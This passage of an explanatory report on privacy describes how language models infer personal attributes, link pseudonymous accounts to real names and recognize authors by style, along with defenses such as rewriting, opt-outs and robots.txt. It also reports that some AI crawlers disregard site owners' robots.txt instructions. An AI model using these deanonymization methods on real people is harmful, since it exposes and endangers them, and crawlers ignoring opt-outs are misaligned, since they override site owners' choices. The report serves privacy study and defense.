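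A published novelist cannot easily withhold the necessary text, because anyone can buy the books. The librarian's years of forum posts might add up to the length of a book or two, but they are short, informal and full of replies to other people. The experiment with novelists therefore gives no direct evidence of how well a model fine-tuned on her posts would imitate her writing. If such fine-tuning worked, someone with her archived posts and a modest budget could do it without access to any company's original training data.

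### Copying a coworker

Colleague Skill, a tool released in March 2026, attempts to copy how someone does their job. The user supplies a coworker's messages and documents, and a language model uses them to write a "skill," a set of instructions that an AI agent reads before it starts a task. The instructions describe the coworker's duties and methods, and how they make decisions and talk to people. An agent that loads them can then take on work in the coworker's name or manner.

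The method is closer to Stanford's interview twins than to the models fine-tuned to imitate novelists. The underlying model stays the same, and all the information about the coworker has to fit into its instructions. Anyone with access to the messages can therefore make a copy of the coworker without training a model, and can reuse the instructions with another model later.

The tool became popular and prompted an "anti-distillation" tool for workers who do not want to be copied. Its popularity is evidence that people are curious about replacing or preserving a colleague's knowledge, but not that the copies are faithful. A fair test would give the coworker and the copy the same unfamiliar tasks, then ask people who know the coworker's work to judge the results without knowing which was which. It would also need a control agent with the same project documents and no information about the person,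 because a capable model may do much of the job well without imitating anyone.

The research on twins offers some indirect evidence. Written notes can preserve facts about a person, since Stanford's twins lost less than one percentage point when bullet points replaced the full interview. A skill built from good documentation could plausibly reproduce a coworker's checklists, preferred software and usual answers to routine questions. The coworker's manner is harder to reproduce. In one of Sawant's methods, a model condensed a blogger's writing into a description of their style. Posts written from that description scored only 0.502 for similarity to the blogger, compared with 0.484 for posts written with no information about the blogger.

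That experiment also shows how such a copy could seem better than it is. When another language model checked the posts for the blogger's distinctive traits, the ones written from a style description scored higher than the blogger's own writing. The description had listed the obvious traits, and the model that wrote the posts had included them. Similarly, a skill that makes an agent use a coworker's catchphrases could impress colleagues even if the agent's decisions are poor.

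Of the things AI might imitate about a person, judgment has the least evidence behind it. Messages and documents record what someone decided more often than why, and they leave out much of what the person noticed. Even two hours of direct questions did not help Stanford's digital twins predict what people would do with real money.

A weak copy can still affect the person it is based on if a manager believes it is good enough to replace them. The librarian would also have little chance to withhold the data. She can turn down a researcher's interview, but her job requires her to send messages and write documents, which her employer and coworkers already have.

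## Posting less and using a pseudonym

The librarian can't stop her employer from keeping her work messages, but she can choose what to write on the gardening forum. Data minimization means giving out no more personal data than a purpose requires. An individual can practice it by withholding a detail, deleting old posts, or keeping separate accounts so that nobody can combine their contents.

Data minimization is also a legal duty for organizations under Article 5 of the GDPR. They may handle only the personal data their purpose requires, and must delete or anonymize it when they no longer need it for that purpose. But a company building a general-purpose chatbot can argue that its purpose requires an enormous amount of text. The GDPR's household exemption may also free a curious neighbor from the duty.

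Posting less can affect all four kinds of modeling. If the librarian never posts a text, developers can't collect it from the forum for training, and nobody there can use it to infer her age or imitate her style. A pseudonym does less, because developers can still train on her posts, and a stranger can still draw inferences from them or imitate them. It mainly hides the link between the posts and her name, so a chatbot asked about her doesn't answer based on what she wrote as a gardener. That protection fails if someone can identify her from the facts in her posts or the way she writes.

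### Facts that posts give away

The 85% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, the first thorough test of attribute inference by language models. The researchers used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labeled with the writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. Of the models tested, GPT-4 matched the labels most often. Because people assigned the labels, the figure measures agreement with their judgments, which may sometimes have been wrong. The models also did worse on the profiles that people found harder. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, therefore treats the risk as an old one that language models speed up.

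Leaving out obvious personal facts is not enough to stop a model from inferring them. A librarian who never names her town can still reveal it by mentioning the date of her last frost and a flood that closed the high street. In the user study *Beyond PII* (2025), participants misjudged what a language model could infer from a text, and they often failed to hide a personal attribute when they rewrote the text.

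### Matching an account to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could go beyond inferring that someone is, say, a librarian of about fifty in a small town, and identify her. In outline, a model summarizes someone's posts into a profile, software searches for known people who fit it, and a model compares the best candidates and rates how likely the match is to be correct. An attacker can then keep only the matches rated most likely to be correct.

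The researchers first gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names, links and usernames removed. All the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, which the researchers used to check the agent's answers. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Its precision was 90% and its recall 67%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each account, and few people were worth that much effort.

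A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from a study that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. It could compare only structured facts, such as employers, cities and programming languages, while a language model can use any remark in a comment. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates, since searching for similar profiles without that step found only 4.4%.

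These people had publicly tied their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they posted. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than typical pseudonymous accounts, and that their recall figures may be too high for other people. They expect precision to fall less, because they see no reason for a cautious system to make more wrong guesses about an average user.

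However, precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find:

precision = correct matches / (correct matches + wrong matches)

Every account in the LinkedIn test had a match. Suppose an employer checks 10,000 forum accounts against a staff list, and only 100 of them belong to staff. If the system finds 45 of those and wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 9,900, it produces about 50 false matches and is wrong more often than right. The employer could set a higher confidence threshold and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated from Reddit data that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of the people who could be matched, with 90% of its reported matches correct.

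Their test on real anonymized interviews is much smaller but closer to the librarian's situation. Anthropic had published partly redacted conversations with 125 scientists. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 of these conversations and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right, but they could not be certain because they had no list of the real names to check against.

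The best evidence that posting less helps comes from a study of film discussions on Reddit. It split each user's comments into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller ones, and tried to match them using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Separate accounts are therefore harder to link if they cover different subjects.

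### Recognizing someone's writing

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television comedy into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper described the test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, in the online magazine The Argument.

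The draft was the start of a political column, and Piper has published many of those. But Claude also named her from a report on a student's schoolwork, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. To check that Claude wasn't using her account details, she had a friend repeat the test on his computer and queried the model through Anthropic's API. Claude's explanations for its answers were often nonsense, so they are little help to a writer who wants to know what to change.

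Others soon tried it. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude named from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude identified a self-described minor internet personality from two new paragraphs on a subject the writer had hardly ever discussed online. But the success rate in this writer's repeated tests fell from about 90% to 15% within a day, for no clear reason. Some readers who tried the same text got other names, and one commenter on the post suspected selective reporting. If a thousand people run the test and it works for ten, those ten are the most likely to post about it.

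After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the same writer reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the new model refused far more often and had never guessed correctly. Readers again had mixed results, and one well-known writer said that Opus 4.8 recognized a 500-word sample but failed on another that Opus 4.7 could identify.

A lucky guess can also look like recognition when the writer is well known. The blogger Dynomight had earlier shown an unpublished post to ten models. Two correctly named Dynomight, and five guessed Scott Alexander. If Alexander had run the same test on his own writing, some of those models might have seemed to recognize him.

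Desai and colleagues' later study found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name very active Reddit users. The study largely addresses the worry about selective reporting because its results include the failures. The model had no web search or list of candidates. It identified the writers of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that a machine-learning conference had never made public, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

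The study also suggests why individual tests disagree. Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the model gave the same answer every time for only a third of comments. It was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the users it knew best, and for almost no comments by users it did not know. A moderately known writer could therefore get a different result from one day to the next. How often the model answers also depends on how people access it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the interface for programmers. The study did not test whether Opus 4.7 or 4.8 could name people, so it can't establish what happened to the LessWrong writer.

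### People with little public writing

Most people are much harder to recognize than Piper. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the same community during the previous year, and 13% when they had posted there between one and 50 times. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. When Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, Claude failed to identify them but sometimes guessed other people in their social circle.

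These limits may not last. Letting Fable 5.2 reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it had slight knowledge of, but only from zero to 8% on accounts it had no knowledge of.

What someone writes about also helps identify them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about 34 new research papers. It named one of the authors for 12% of papers from topic keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Among published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. A writer can therefore reduce the risk of being identified by leaving out revealing content, even without disguising their style.

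If the librarian posts on the forum often enough and developers train a model on it, the model might recognize her username from something she wrote unsigned elsewhere, such as a review of her employer. The facts in her forum posts might then lead to her name. If her posts are too obscure for a model to recognize her writing, that protects her only from the first step, because a model can match facts through a web search without having learned anything about her in advance.

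A pseudonym doesn't prevent imitation either. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit community, with no writing samples, and asked it for two comments in that user's style. For 45% of the 166 accounts it both knew and could recognize, the same model later attributed at least one of the imitations to the real user. No human readers judged the imitations, so they may have been less convincing to people. Deleting the account would not have changed what the model had already learned.

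### Rewriting and deleting

A person who doesn't want to write less can edit what they write instead. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model describe an author's habits and then rewrite the author's texts without those habits. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated interviews from public facts about real people and tested several edits against AI systems, most of which could search the web.

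| Text and edit | What tried to identify the person | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, rewritten to hide style (Khan and colleagues) | Classifier trained on the same ten authors | 66 | 26 |
| Online reviews, rewritten to hide style (Khan and colleagues) | Classifier trained on the same nine authors | 77 | 21 |
| Reddit comments, paraphrased by AI (Desai and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
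| Interviews, names masked (Wen and Li) | Average of 12 AI setups | 75% | 62% |
| Interviews, names masked and text paraphrased (Wen and Li) | Average of 12 AI setups | 75% | 46% |
| Interviews, identifying details replaced with false ones (Wen and Li) | Average of 12 AI setups | 75% | 34% |

Khan and colleagues' scores combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The other figures are the percentage of texts whose author or subject the system identified. The starting figure of 75% is high because Wen and Li tested the edits on 143 interviews that at least one setup had already identified. The best setups identified just under half of all 822 interviews, and the people interviewed had unusually large public footprints.

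Rewriting for style worked best against small classifiers that had to choose among nine or ten authors. Even then, an attacker who knew about the defense raised the classifier's score from 21 to 35 by retraining it on rewritten reviews. Evidence from older systems can also understate the risk. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that an agent built on GPT-4.1 almost never found a journalist's name without a prepared database of candidates, whereas the models in Desai and colleagues' study often needed no list.

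Paraphrasing a text preserves most of its facts, and an agent that can search the web may need only those facts to identify someone. Even after Wen and Li masked the names, at least one setup could identify 85% of the people. Adding false details worked better, and prevented every setup from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. An edit can also harm someone else if it leads a model to name the wrong person. Before any editing, when a model had found the right name in its search results but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

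These edits make posting less useful. If the librarian gives a false town, other gardeners will tell her to plant at the wrong time. If she leaves out the soil, the weather and what went wrong last year, she has little left to ask about. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about online communities in general, where the details that identify people also make the conversation worth having. Piper argues that anonymity lets people say true or important things that could lose them a job, and notes that for most of American history gay people like her could hardly have described their lives under their own names. For a whistleblower or a survivor of abuse, the safest course under data minimization may be to say nothing, which defeats the purpose of having a pseudonym.

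There is less direct evidence for deleting old posts than for rewriting, because none of these experiments removed a person's posts and then tried to identify that person again. The film results suggest that deletion should help against someone who searches the live web, since fewer posts leave fewer facts to match. But as with the photographs in CommonPool, deletion doesn't remove copies in archives, downloaded datasets or data brokers' files, and it doesn't change models already trained on the posts.

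The librarian could also abandon her account and start a new one under another name. Lermen and colleagues tested something similar by splitting the histories of about 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later profiles, a year apart. At 99% precision, their system matched about a third of the earlier profiles to the right later ones. These users were not trying to hide the connection, and someone who changed subjects and didn't mention their circumstances would presumably be harder to match. But if the librarian returned to the same forum and wrote about the same greenhouse, clay soil and slug problem, a new username might not protect her for long.

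## What other people's data reveals about someone who withholds their own

Suppose the librarian gives up the forum and never joins a social network. Other people's data can still expose her in two ways. Someone who knows her can disclose a fact about her, by captioning a photograph, mentioning her birthday or uploading a contact list that includes her phone number. A company can also learn a pattern from strangers' data, such as what people who read certain websites tend to earn, and apply it to her. Asking her friends to be more careful could limit the first kind of exposure, but she has no way to ask the same of the millions of strangers behind the second.

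### Facts that friends disclose

In 2013, a bug at Facebook exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about six million users to their friends. Some people then noticed that Facebook held phone numbers they had never given it. The company had collected the numbers from contact lists their friends had uploaded, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. A file assembled from what other people disclose is called a shadow profile.

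A platform could also build a shadow profile of someone with no account. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested this with archived pages from Friendster, a social network that closed in 2015. According to his lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, he used the site's first 20 million users, about three million of whom had public information on their profiles. He retraced the site's growth, using data from people who had already joined to predict the relationship status and sexual orientation of people who had not yet joined. This works because friendships follow patterns. For example, married people tend to have married friends, and men who identified as gay were more likely than others to be friends with gay men.

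The predictions improved as the network grew and as more of its users disclosed their contacts, and the same rise in disclosure helped more in a large network than in a small one. Garcia deliberately used simple methods and only public data, and he points out that the study shows that a platform could make such predictions, not that any does. Gizmodo reported that in an earlier paper, his group predicted sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Those figures are hard to interpret, because a program that labeled everyone heterosexual would be right about most people.

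*Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) gives clearer numbers by predicting where 1,017 Twitter users lived from their friends' locations. For each user, the researchers considered only frequently mentioned friends who had joined Twitter before the user and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign of sharing a contact list. They guessed that the user lived in the most common city among those friends. Half of the guesses were within 69 kilometers of the right place, and 32% were the right city. Guesses based on randomly chosen users missed by a median of 6,309 kilometers, but that baseline is easy to beat because those users came from all over the world.

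Everyone in both studies eventually joined the network, and the Twitter researchers identified each person's friends from tweets the person posted after joining. Someone who never joins posts no tweets, so a platform would have to rely on members' contact lists, which mix close friends with dentists and plumbers. Even so, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that members' email contacts were enough to work out many of the relationships between pairs of non-members.

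A small number of users can expose many others. Cambridge Analytica, a British company, obtained Facebook data through an app that collected information about the friends of anyone who installed it. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* calculates that the reported 270,000 installations should have exposed 68 million American profiles, or about 32% of the network. Facebook later put the number at 70.6 million.

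The librarian would therefore need nearly all of her friends to cooperate. Suppose ten of them use a platform and each independently opts out of sharing contacts with a probability of one half. The chance that at least one does not opt out is:

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 1,023/1,024 ≈ 99.9%

If a person has ten friends and each independently has a 90% chance of opting out, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of them shares their contacts. Garcia and colleagues found that more than 78% of Twitter users shared theirs. At that rate, all ten friends would opt out in about one in four million cases.

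Real friends don't decide independently, so a circle of privacy-minded people would be better protected than this calculation suggests. The harm also depends on the type of information. One friend is enough to reveal her phone number, but a good guess at her town may require data from several.

### Predicting someone's words from their contacts

Friends' posts can also help predict what someone will write. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) examines how well any method could guess a Twitter user's next word from earlier posts. It uses 30.9 million posts from 927 users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most.

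The researchers measured the entropy rate, *h*, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next word. An uncertainty of *h* bits is equivalent to choosing among 2^*h* equally likely words. Given a typical user's own earlier posts, *h* was about 6.6 bits, or 97 equally likely words, although these users had vocabularies of around 5,000 words. The researchers calculated from *h* that a perfect method using those posts could correctly guess at most 53% of a user's words, on average.

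They then replaced the user's own posts with those of the user's contacts. One contact's posts usually revealed much less than the user's own, but the posts of eight or nine contacts together revealed as much. They also extended the trend to estimate the most that posts from an unlimited number of contacts could reveal.

| Posts available | Estimated ceiling on correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Strangers' posts | 51.2% |
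| Contacts' posts | 60.8% |
| Contacts' posts and the user's own | 64.0% |

The study is best known for the ratio of the last two figures. Since 60.8 is 95% of 64.0, a platform could in principle keep 95% of its predictive accuracy about someone who deletes their account. But much of that accuracy doesn't depend on the person's friends. Strangers' posts alone reach 80% of the highest ceiling, because people who write in English use many of the same phrases and discuss the same news. Contacts supply 9.6 of the remaining 12.8 percentage points, or three quarters. That is still a large share, but it leaves a quarter for the person to protect, compared with the 5% implied by the first ratio.

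Bagrow and colleagues calculated how accurate predictions could be, but did not build a system to make them. Predicting someone's next word is also different from learning a fact about them. The users they studied were active on Twitter, so contacts' posts could include conversations with them. The researchers acknowledge that friends might post differently after someone left, and that the information in old posts would go out of date.

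The ceiling applies to methods that use only the posts in question. A current language model also draws on what it learned from other text, so it might exceed these figures, but the additional accuracy would come from general patterns and not from her friends.

### Patterns learned from strangers

Target's pregnancy predictions, mentioned earlier, depended on customers who had volunteered the information, some by signing up for the shop's baby shower registry. Analysts looked for purchases that set these women apart, then searched other customers' records for the same purchases. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority." When a few people disclose a trait, a company can infer it about everyone who resembles them in more visible ways. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal matters less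 as the people who consent become a more representative sample.

A random sample of 1,000 people is usually enough to estimate a proportion to within about three percentage points, whether the population is one million or 100 million. If 99% of a large retailer's customers refused to share their data and the rest were typical, the retailer's estimates about its customers as a whole would lose very little accuracy.

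People who consent to share their data may differ from those who refuse. For example, women who join a baby registry may shop differently from women who are hiding a pregnancy. A rule for predicting pregnancy, learned from registry members' purchases, could miss many of the women who are hiding one, and could also flag customers who are not pregnant. If most people refuse, some of them may escape detection and others may be harmed by wrong guesses.

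A company also needs some information about a person before it can apply a pattern to them. Target had purchase records, and Facebook could use the web browsing of people who had never joined. *Facebook Shadow Profiles* (Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues, 2022) examined the desktop browsing of about 5,000 Americans in 2016. Many websites carried Facebook's "Like" and "Share" buttons, which let the company track visitors even if they never clicked them. Facebook could track 38% of nonusers' browsing time, almost as much as the 41% it could track of its users' time outside its own site.

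The 2024 version of *Facebook Shadow Profiles* also reports that Facebook could accurately predict nonusers' age and gender from their browsing. Facebook's users tell the company their age and gender and visit many of the same websites as nonusers, so their data can show which browsing habits go with which ages and genders. As with Friendster, the results show what the company was able to do. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told lawmakers in 2018 that he did not know about shadow profiles. Regulators and browser makers have since restricted some kinds of tracking, but the researchers expect companies to replace them with others.

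Retailers and advertisers typically build a separate model for each trait they want to predict, while a language model learns many patterns at once. That is probably how GPT-4o inferred some facts about people from their names. But general patterns are a poor guide to an individual when the model has little other information about that person, as with the digital twins that defaulted to population averages. The librarian is most exposed when a company or a stranger can combine such a pattern with specific information about her, such as her purchases or old forum posts.

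### What differential privacy guarantees

A developer could promise that no individual's data will have much effect on its model. The strictest form of this promise is differential privacy, which Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes for a database in which each row holds one person's data. A procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by at most one row, and for every set *S* of possible outputs:

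Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*K* can be any analysis that includes some randomness, such as a survey average with random noise added, and *K*(*D*) is its output from dataset *D*. For an AI model, *K* would be the training procedure and *K*(*D*) the weights. The symbol ∈ means "is in," Pr is the probability over *K*'s random choices, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection.

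Suppose *D* includes the librarian's row, *D*′ is the same dataset without it, and ε is 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.11 and the rule applies in both directions, adding or removing her row can make any result at most 11% more likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows.

If ε were zero, her data would have no effect on the analysis. Neither would anyone else's, because adding and removing rows one at a time can turn any dataset into any other. The analysis would give the same results whatever the data contained, so a useful analysis needs an ε above zero.

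Even if the librarian's data had no influence, other people could still draw conclusions about her. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would rise whether or not Mary had taken part, because her insurer knows she smokes and can apply the finding to her.

Suppose a study follows 10,000 smokers, 1,500 of whom develop cancer, and 10,000 nonsmokers, 100 of whom do. An insurer that knew only the overall rate would put the risk for Mary, a smoker, at 8%. After learning the rate among smokers, it would raise its estimate to 15%. If Mary is one of the smokers in the study who developed cancer and she withdraws her data, the rate among smokers becomes 1,499 out of 9,999, or 14.99%. Her withdrawal lowers the estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while everyone else's data nearly doubled it.

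Differential privacy also gives weaker protection against friends' disclosures. If a colleague writes about the librarian's illness, that fact is in the colleague's row. The guarantee limits the effect of that row too, so a single mention should have little influence on the model. But if ten colleagues mention the illness, the limit for all ten rows together is e^(10ε). With ε at 0.1, ten rows can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, compared with 1.11 times for one row.

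### Why people sell their data cheaply

If other people's data already reveals most of what someone wants to hide, withholding their own data protects very little, and they may as well sell it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an economic model.

In the simplest version, a platform wants to estimate one trait for each of two people. The correlation between their traits is ρ, the Greek letter rho, so data about one person also helps the platform estimate the other's trait. The researchers measure leaked information by how much the data reduces the platform's average squared error. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1, while each person values a unit of privacy at *v*. If the other person is selling, the platform only has to pay for the information that her own data adds:

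price = *v* × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))

The table applies the model to three levels of correlation. The third column is also the price she receives if *v* is 1.

| Correlation | Leaked by the other person's data | Added by her own data | Highest *v* at which both still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.408 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 2.8 |

At a correlation of 0.9, she loses 0.627 units of privacy in total but is paid for only 0.222. She values privacy as much as before, but the price has fallen because withholding her own data would protect less of her privacy. In VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, Acemoglu and his coauthors argue that when other people are revealing the same information, a reluctance to pay for privacy doesn't show that people place little value on it, though economists have often read it that way.

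The last column shows how this can leave people worse off overall. At a correlation of 0.9, both people sell even if they value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Both would be better off if they both refused, and neither would then want to sell at the prices on offer. But if one is already selling, the other gains nothing by refusing. The model assumes that the platform can steer them toward both selling.

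In this model, the data market works well if the people who care most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's. Problems arise when their traits correlate with those of people who are happy to sell their data, and if they value their privacy highly enough, closing the market would raise total welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition between platforms does not solve this. As one remedy, they propose that an intermediary process each person's data before the platform receives it, removing whatever correlates with other people's information.

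The model shows that these effects can occur but not how large they are in practice. It also assumes that the platform already knows how people's traits correlate, so it leaves out how a company like Target learns these correlations. Real users seldom negotiate a price. They usually receive a free service in return for their data, and many may not know what that data reveals about others.

### Whether an inference wrongs anyone

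Some people would say that inferring from general patterns is an ordinary use of knowledge and wrongs nobody. Mary's insurer took nothing from her and broke no confidence. Dwork adds that the study helps Mary, who learns of the danger and joins a program to quit smoking. *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, a keynote presentation, describes the link between smoking and cancer as "exactly the sort of information we want to be able to learn." If every inference required consent, Mary's doctor would need her permission before applying the study to her, and any smoker could veto research on all the others.

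This is a good argument against giving individuals control over general knowledge, but it doesn't justify every use of that knowledge. The finding that smoking causes cancer is about smokers in general, while the decision to raise Mary's premium is about Mary. The insurer could have chosen not to raise it, and a law could forbid the increase. Learning what pregnant women buy doesn't have to harm anyone, but acting on a guess that a particular teenager is pregnant might. People have always made such guesses about their neighbors, but a company can make them about millions of customers, who may never find out and so can't correct the mistakes.

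The argument also does not justify disclosures by friends. The librarian's phone number is not general knowledge, and Facebook could hold it only because someone who had it passed it on. Garcia's predictions combine a general pattern, that friends tend to be alike, with specific information about who someone's friends are. A rule could forbid platforms from keeping the contact details of people who have no account, without requiring anyone to forget the general pattern.

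Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest medicine as a guide. Patients and research volunteers sign consent forms, but for unusual or risky procedures, reviewers must first agree that the likely benefits justify the risks. If regulators reviewed inferences in a similar way, they would decide whether insurers may charge smokers more or shops may predict pregnancies. Their decision would protect Mary and the librarian no matter how many other people had shared their own data. Some legal theories go further and treat data itself as a collective matter.

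## Opt-out requests and registries

The librarian can already ask the organizations that hold her data to stop using it, whatever lawmakers decide about inferences. For such a request to work, six steps have to succeed. She has to learn that an organization uses her data and prove that she is entitled to object. The organization has to find her records, pass the request on to any companies that handle data for it, and avoid collecting the same data again later. Someone also has to check that the organization did all this. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

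Some companies offer an objection form, which covers only their own use of the data. Website owners can publish a signal to ask many companies not to crawl their sites, and California runs a registry that sends one person's request to hundreds of companies.

### Objecting to Meta's AI training

In May 2025, Meta began training its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, including posts from years earlier. Meta relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground, so users have the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains how people can object.

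The form is easy for account holders to use. They can object from within the app, so Meta knows which account the objection concerns and they have little to prove. They don't have to give a reason, although Article 21 would allow Meta to ask for one. Meta confirms each objection in the app or by email. One objection covers all of a user's linked accounts, but each unlinked account needs a separate objection.

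Many users never reach the form because they don't know about the training. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany reported by noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, 27% had not heard of Meta's AI training plans. 40% of Instagram users remembered a notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered an email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Only 7% of users wanted Meta to train AI on their data.

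noyb commissioned the survey from the Gallup Institute while it was considering a class action against Meta, and the results support its case, because users' reasonable expectations count in the legitimate-interest test. Some of the other 93% may simply not care, and people forget notices they have read. noyb also applied the German results to Meta's 274 million or more users across the EU, where awareness may differ from country to country. Still, an opt-out treats someone who missed the email in the same way as someone who read it and was happy to take part. Had Meta asked for consent, it could not have used the posts of people who had never heard of the plan.

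An objection also leaves out a good deal of material about the objector. If a colleague posts a public photograph of the librarian at a staff party, Meta can train on it unless the colleague objects too. HmbBfDI suggests asking the colleague to object or to delete the picture. Meta also says it trains on conversations with its chatbot, and it offers no way to object to this. Even if the librarian never uses the chatbot, her sister may ask it for advice about her, and Meta can train on that conversation.

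An objection to Meta applies only to future training. Someone who objected in August 2025 could not take back posts Meta had used since May because, according to the Hamburg authority, nobody can currently remove the posts' influence from a trained model. Objections from 2024 remain valid if Meta confirmed them at the time.

Opting out is harder for people without an account. Meta has trained on public web pages and on data it licensed from other companies, and it has a separate form for objecting to this, which asks for more details and supporting documents. To use it, the librarian would have to suspect that Meta had collected her employer's staff page and provide evidence that the page was about her. Meta would then have to find every copy of the page in its training data, and any other pages that mention her, without confusing her with other people of the same name.

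Meta's confirmation shows that the company has accepted an objection, but neither the account holder nor an outsider can easily check whether Meta left the account holder's posts out of its next model. Checking would require access to the training data or an audit by someone who had it.

### Signals to web crawlers

A website owner can use a robots.txt file to refuse many developers at once, with a separate rule for each crawler. For example, a gardening forum could ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site. Unlike with individual requests, nobody has the difficulty of proving their identity or finding a particular person's records, because the rule covers every page on the site, whoever the page is about.

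The robots.txt format dates from the 1990s and controls where a crawler may go, but not what its operator does with the pages afterward. A site owner who wants to block AI training without disappearing from search engines has to know which crawlers collect pages for training and which for search, and add new ones to the file as they appear. If one crawler collects pages for both purposes, the owner may have to accept both or refuse both.

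In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences. The group is developing a common vocabulary for stating which uses a site allows, and a way to attach these statements to robots.txt or to individual pages. A site could then permit search and refuse training in a single rule, without listing every crawler by name. Developers could no longer say that a site's wishes were unclear, but the standard itself would not force anyone to respect them.

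Web crawlers do not always follow existing opt-out signals such as robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, studied crawler visits to their university's websites. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Studies of server logs may miss some violations, because a crawler can be disguised as an ordinary visitor's browser.

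The startup Spawning tried to give creators a way to opt out without running a website. Its search tool let people look for their images in public training datasets and add them to a Do Not Train registry. The registry worked only if developers chose to check it before training. It identified images by web address, so the same picture at another address needed a separate entry. The librarian would have to find each copy of a staff photograph and register it before a developer used it.

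EU copyright law lets rights holders refuse commercial text and data mining, including by a machine-readable signal, and a developer that copies their work anyway may infringe copyright. But the right to refuse belongs to the copyright holder, who may not be the person the work describes. A photographer or an employer may own the rights to the librarian's picture.

None of the material about the librarian is on a website she controls. Her employer decides whether crawlers may collect the photographs, the forum's owner decides about her posts, and the history society or its hosting platform decides about the video. Even if she persuaded all of them to block AI crawlers, a developer could still collect a photograph from a local newspaper that had reprinted it. The forum's owner could also block crawlers in order to sell the posts to an AI company.

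Even if every crawler obeyed an opt-out signal, the signal would affect only new data collection. It would not stop a stranger from pasting a person's posts into a chatbot.

### Writing to data brokers one at a time

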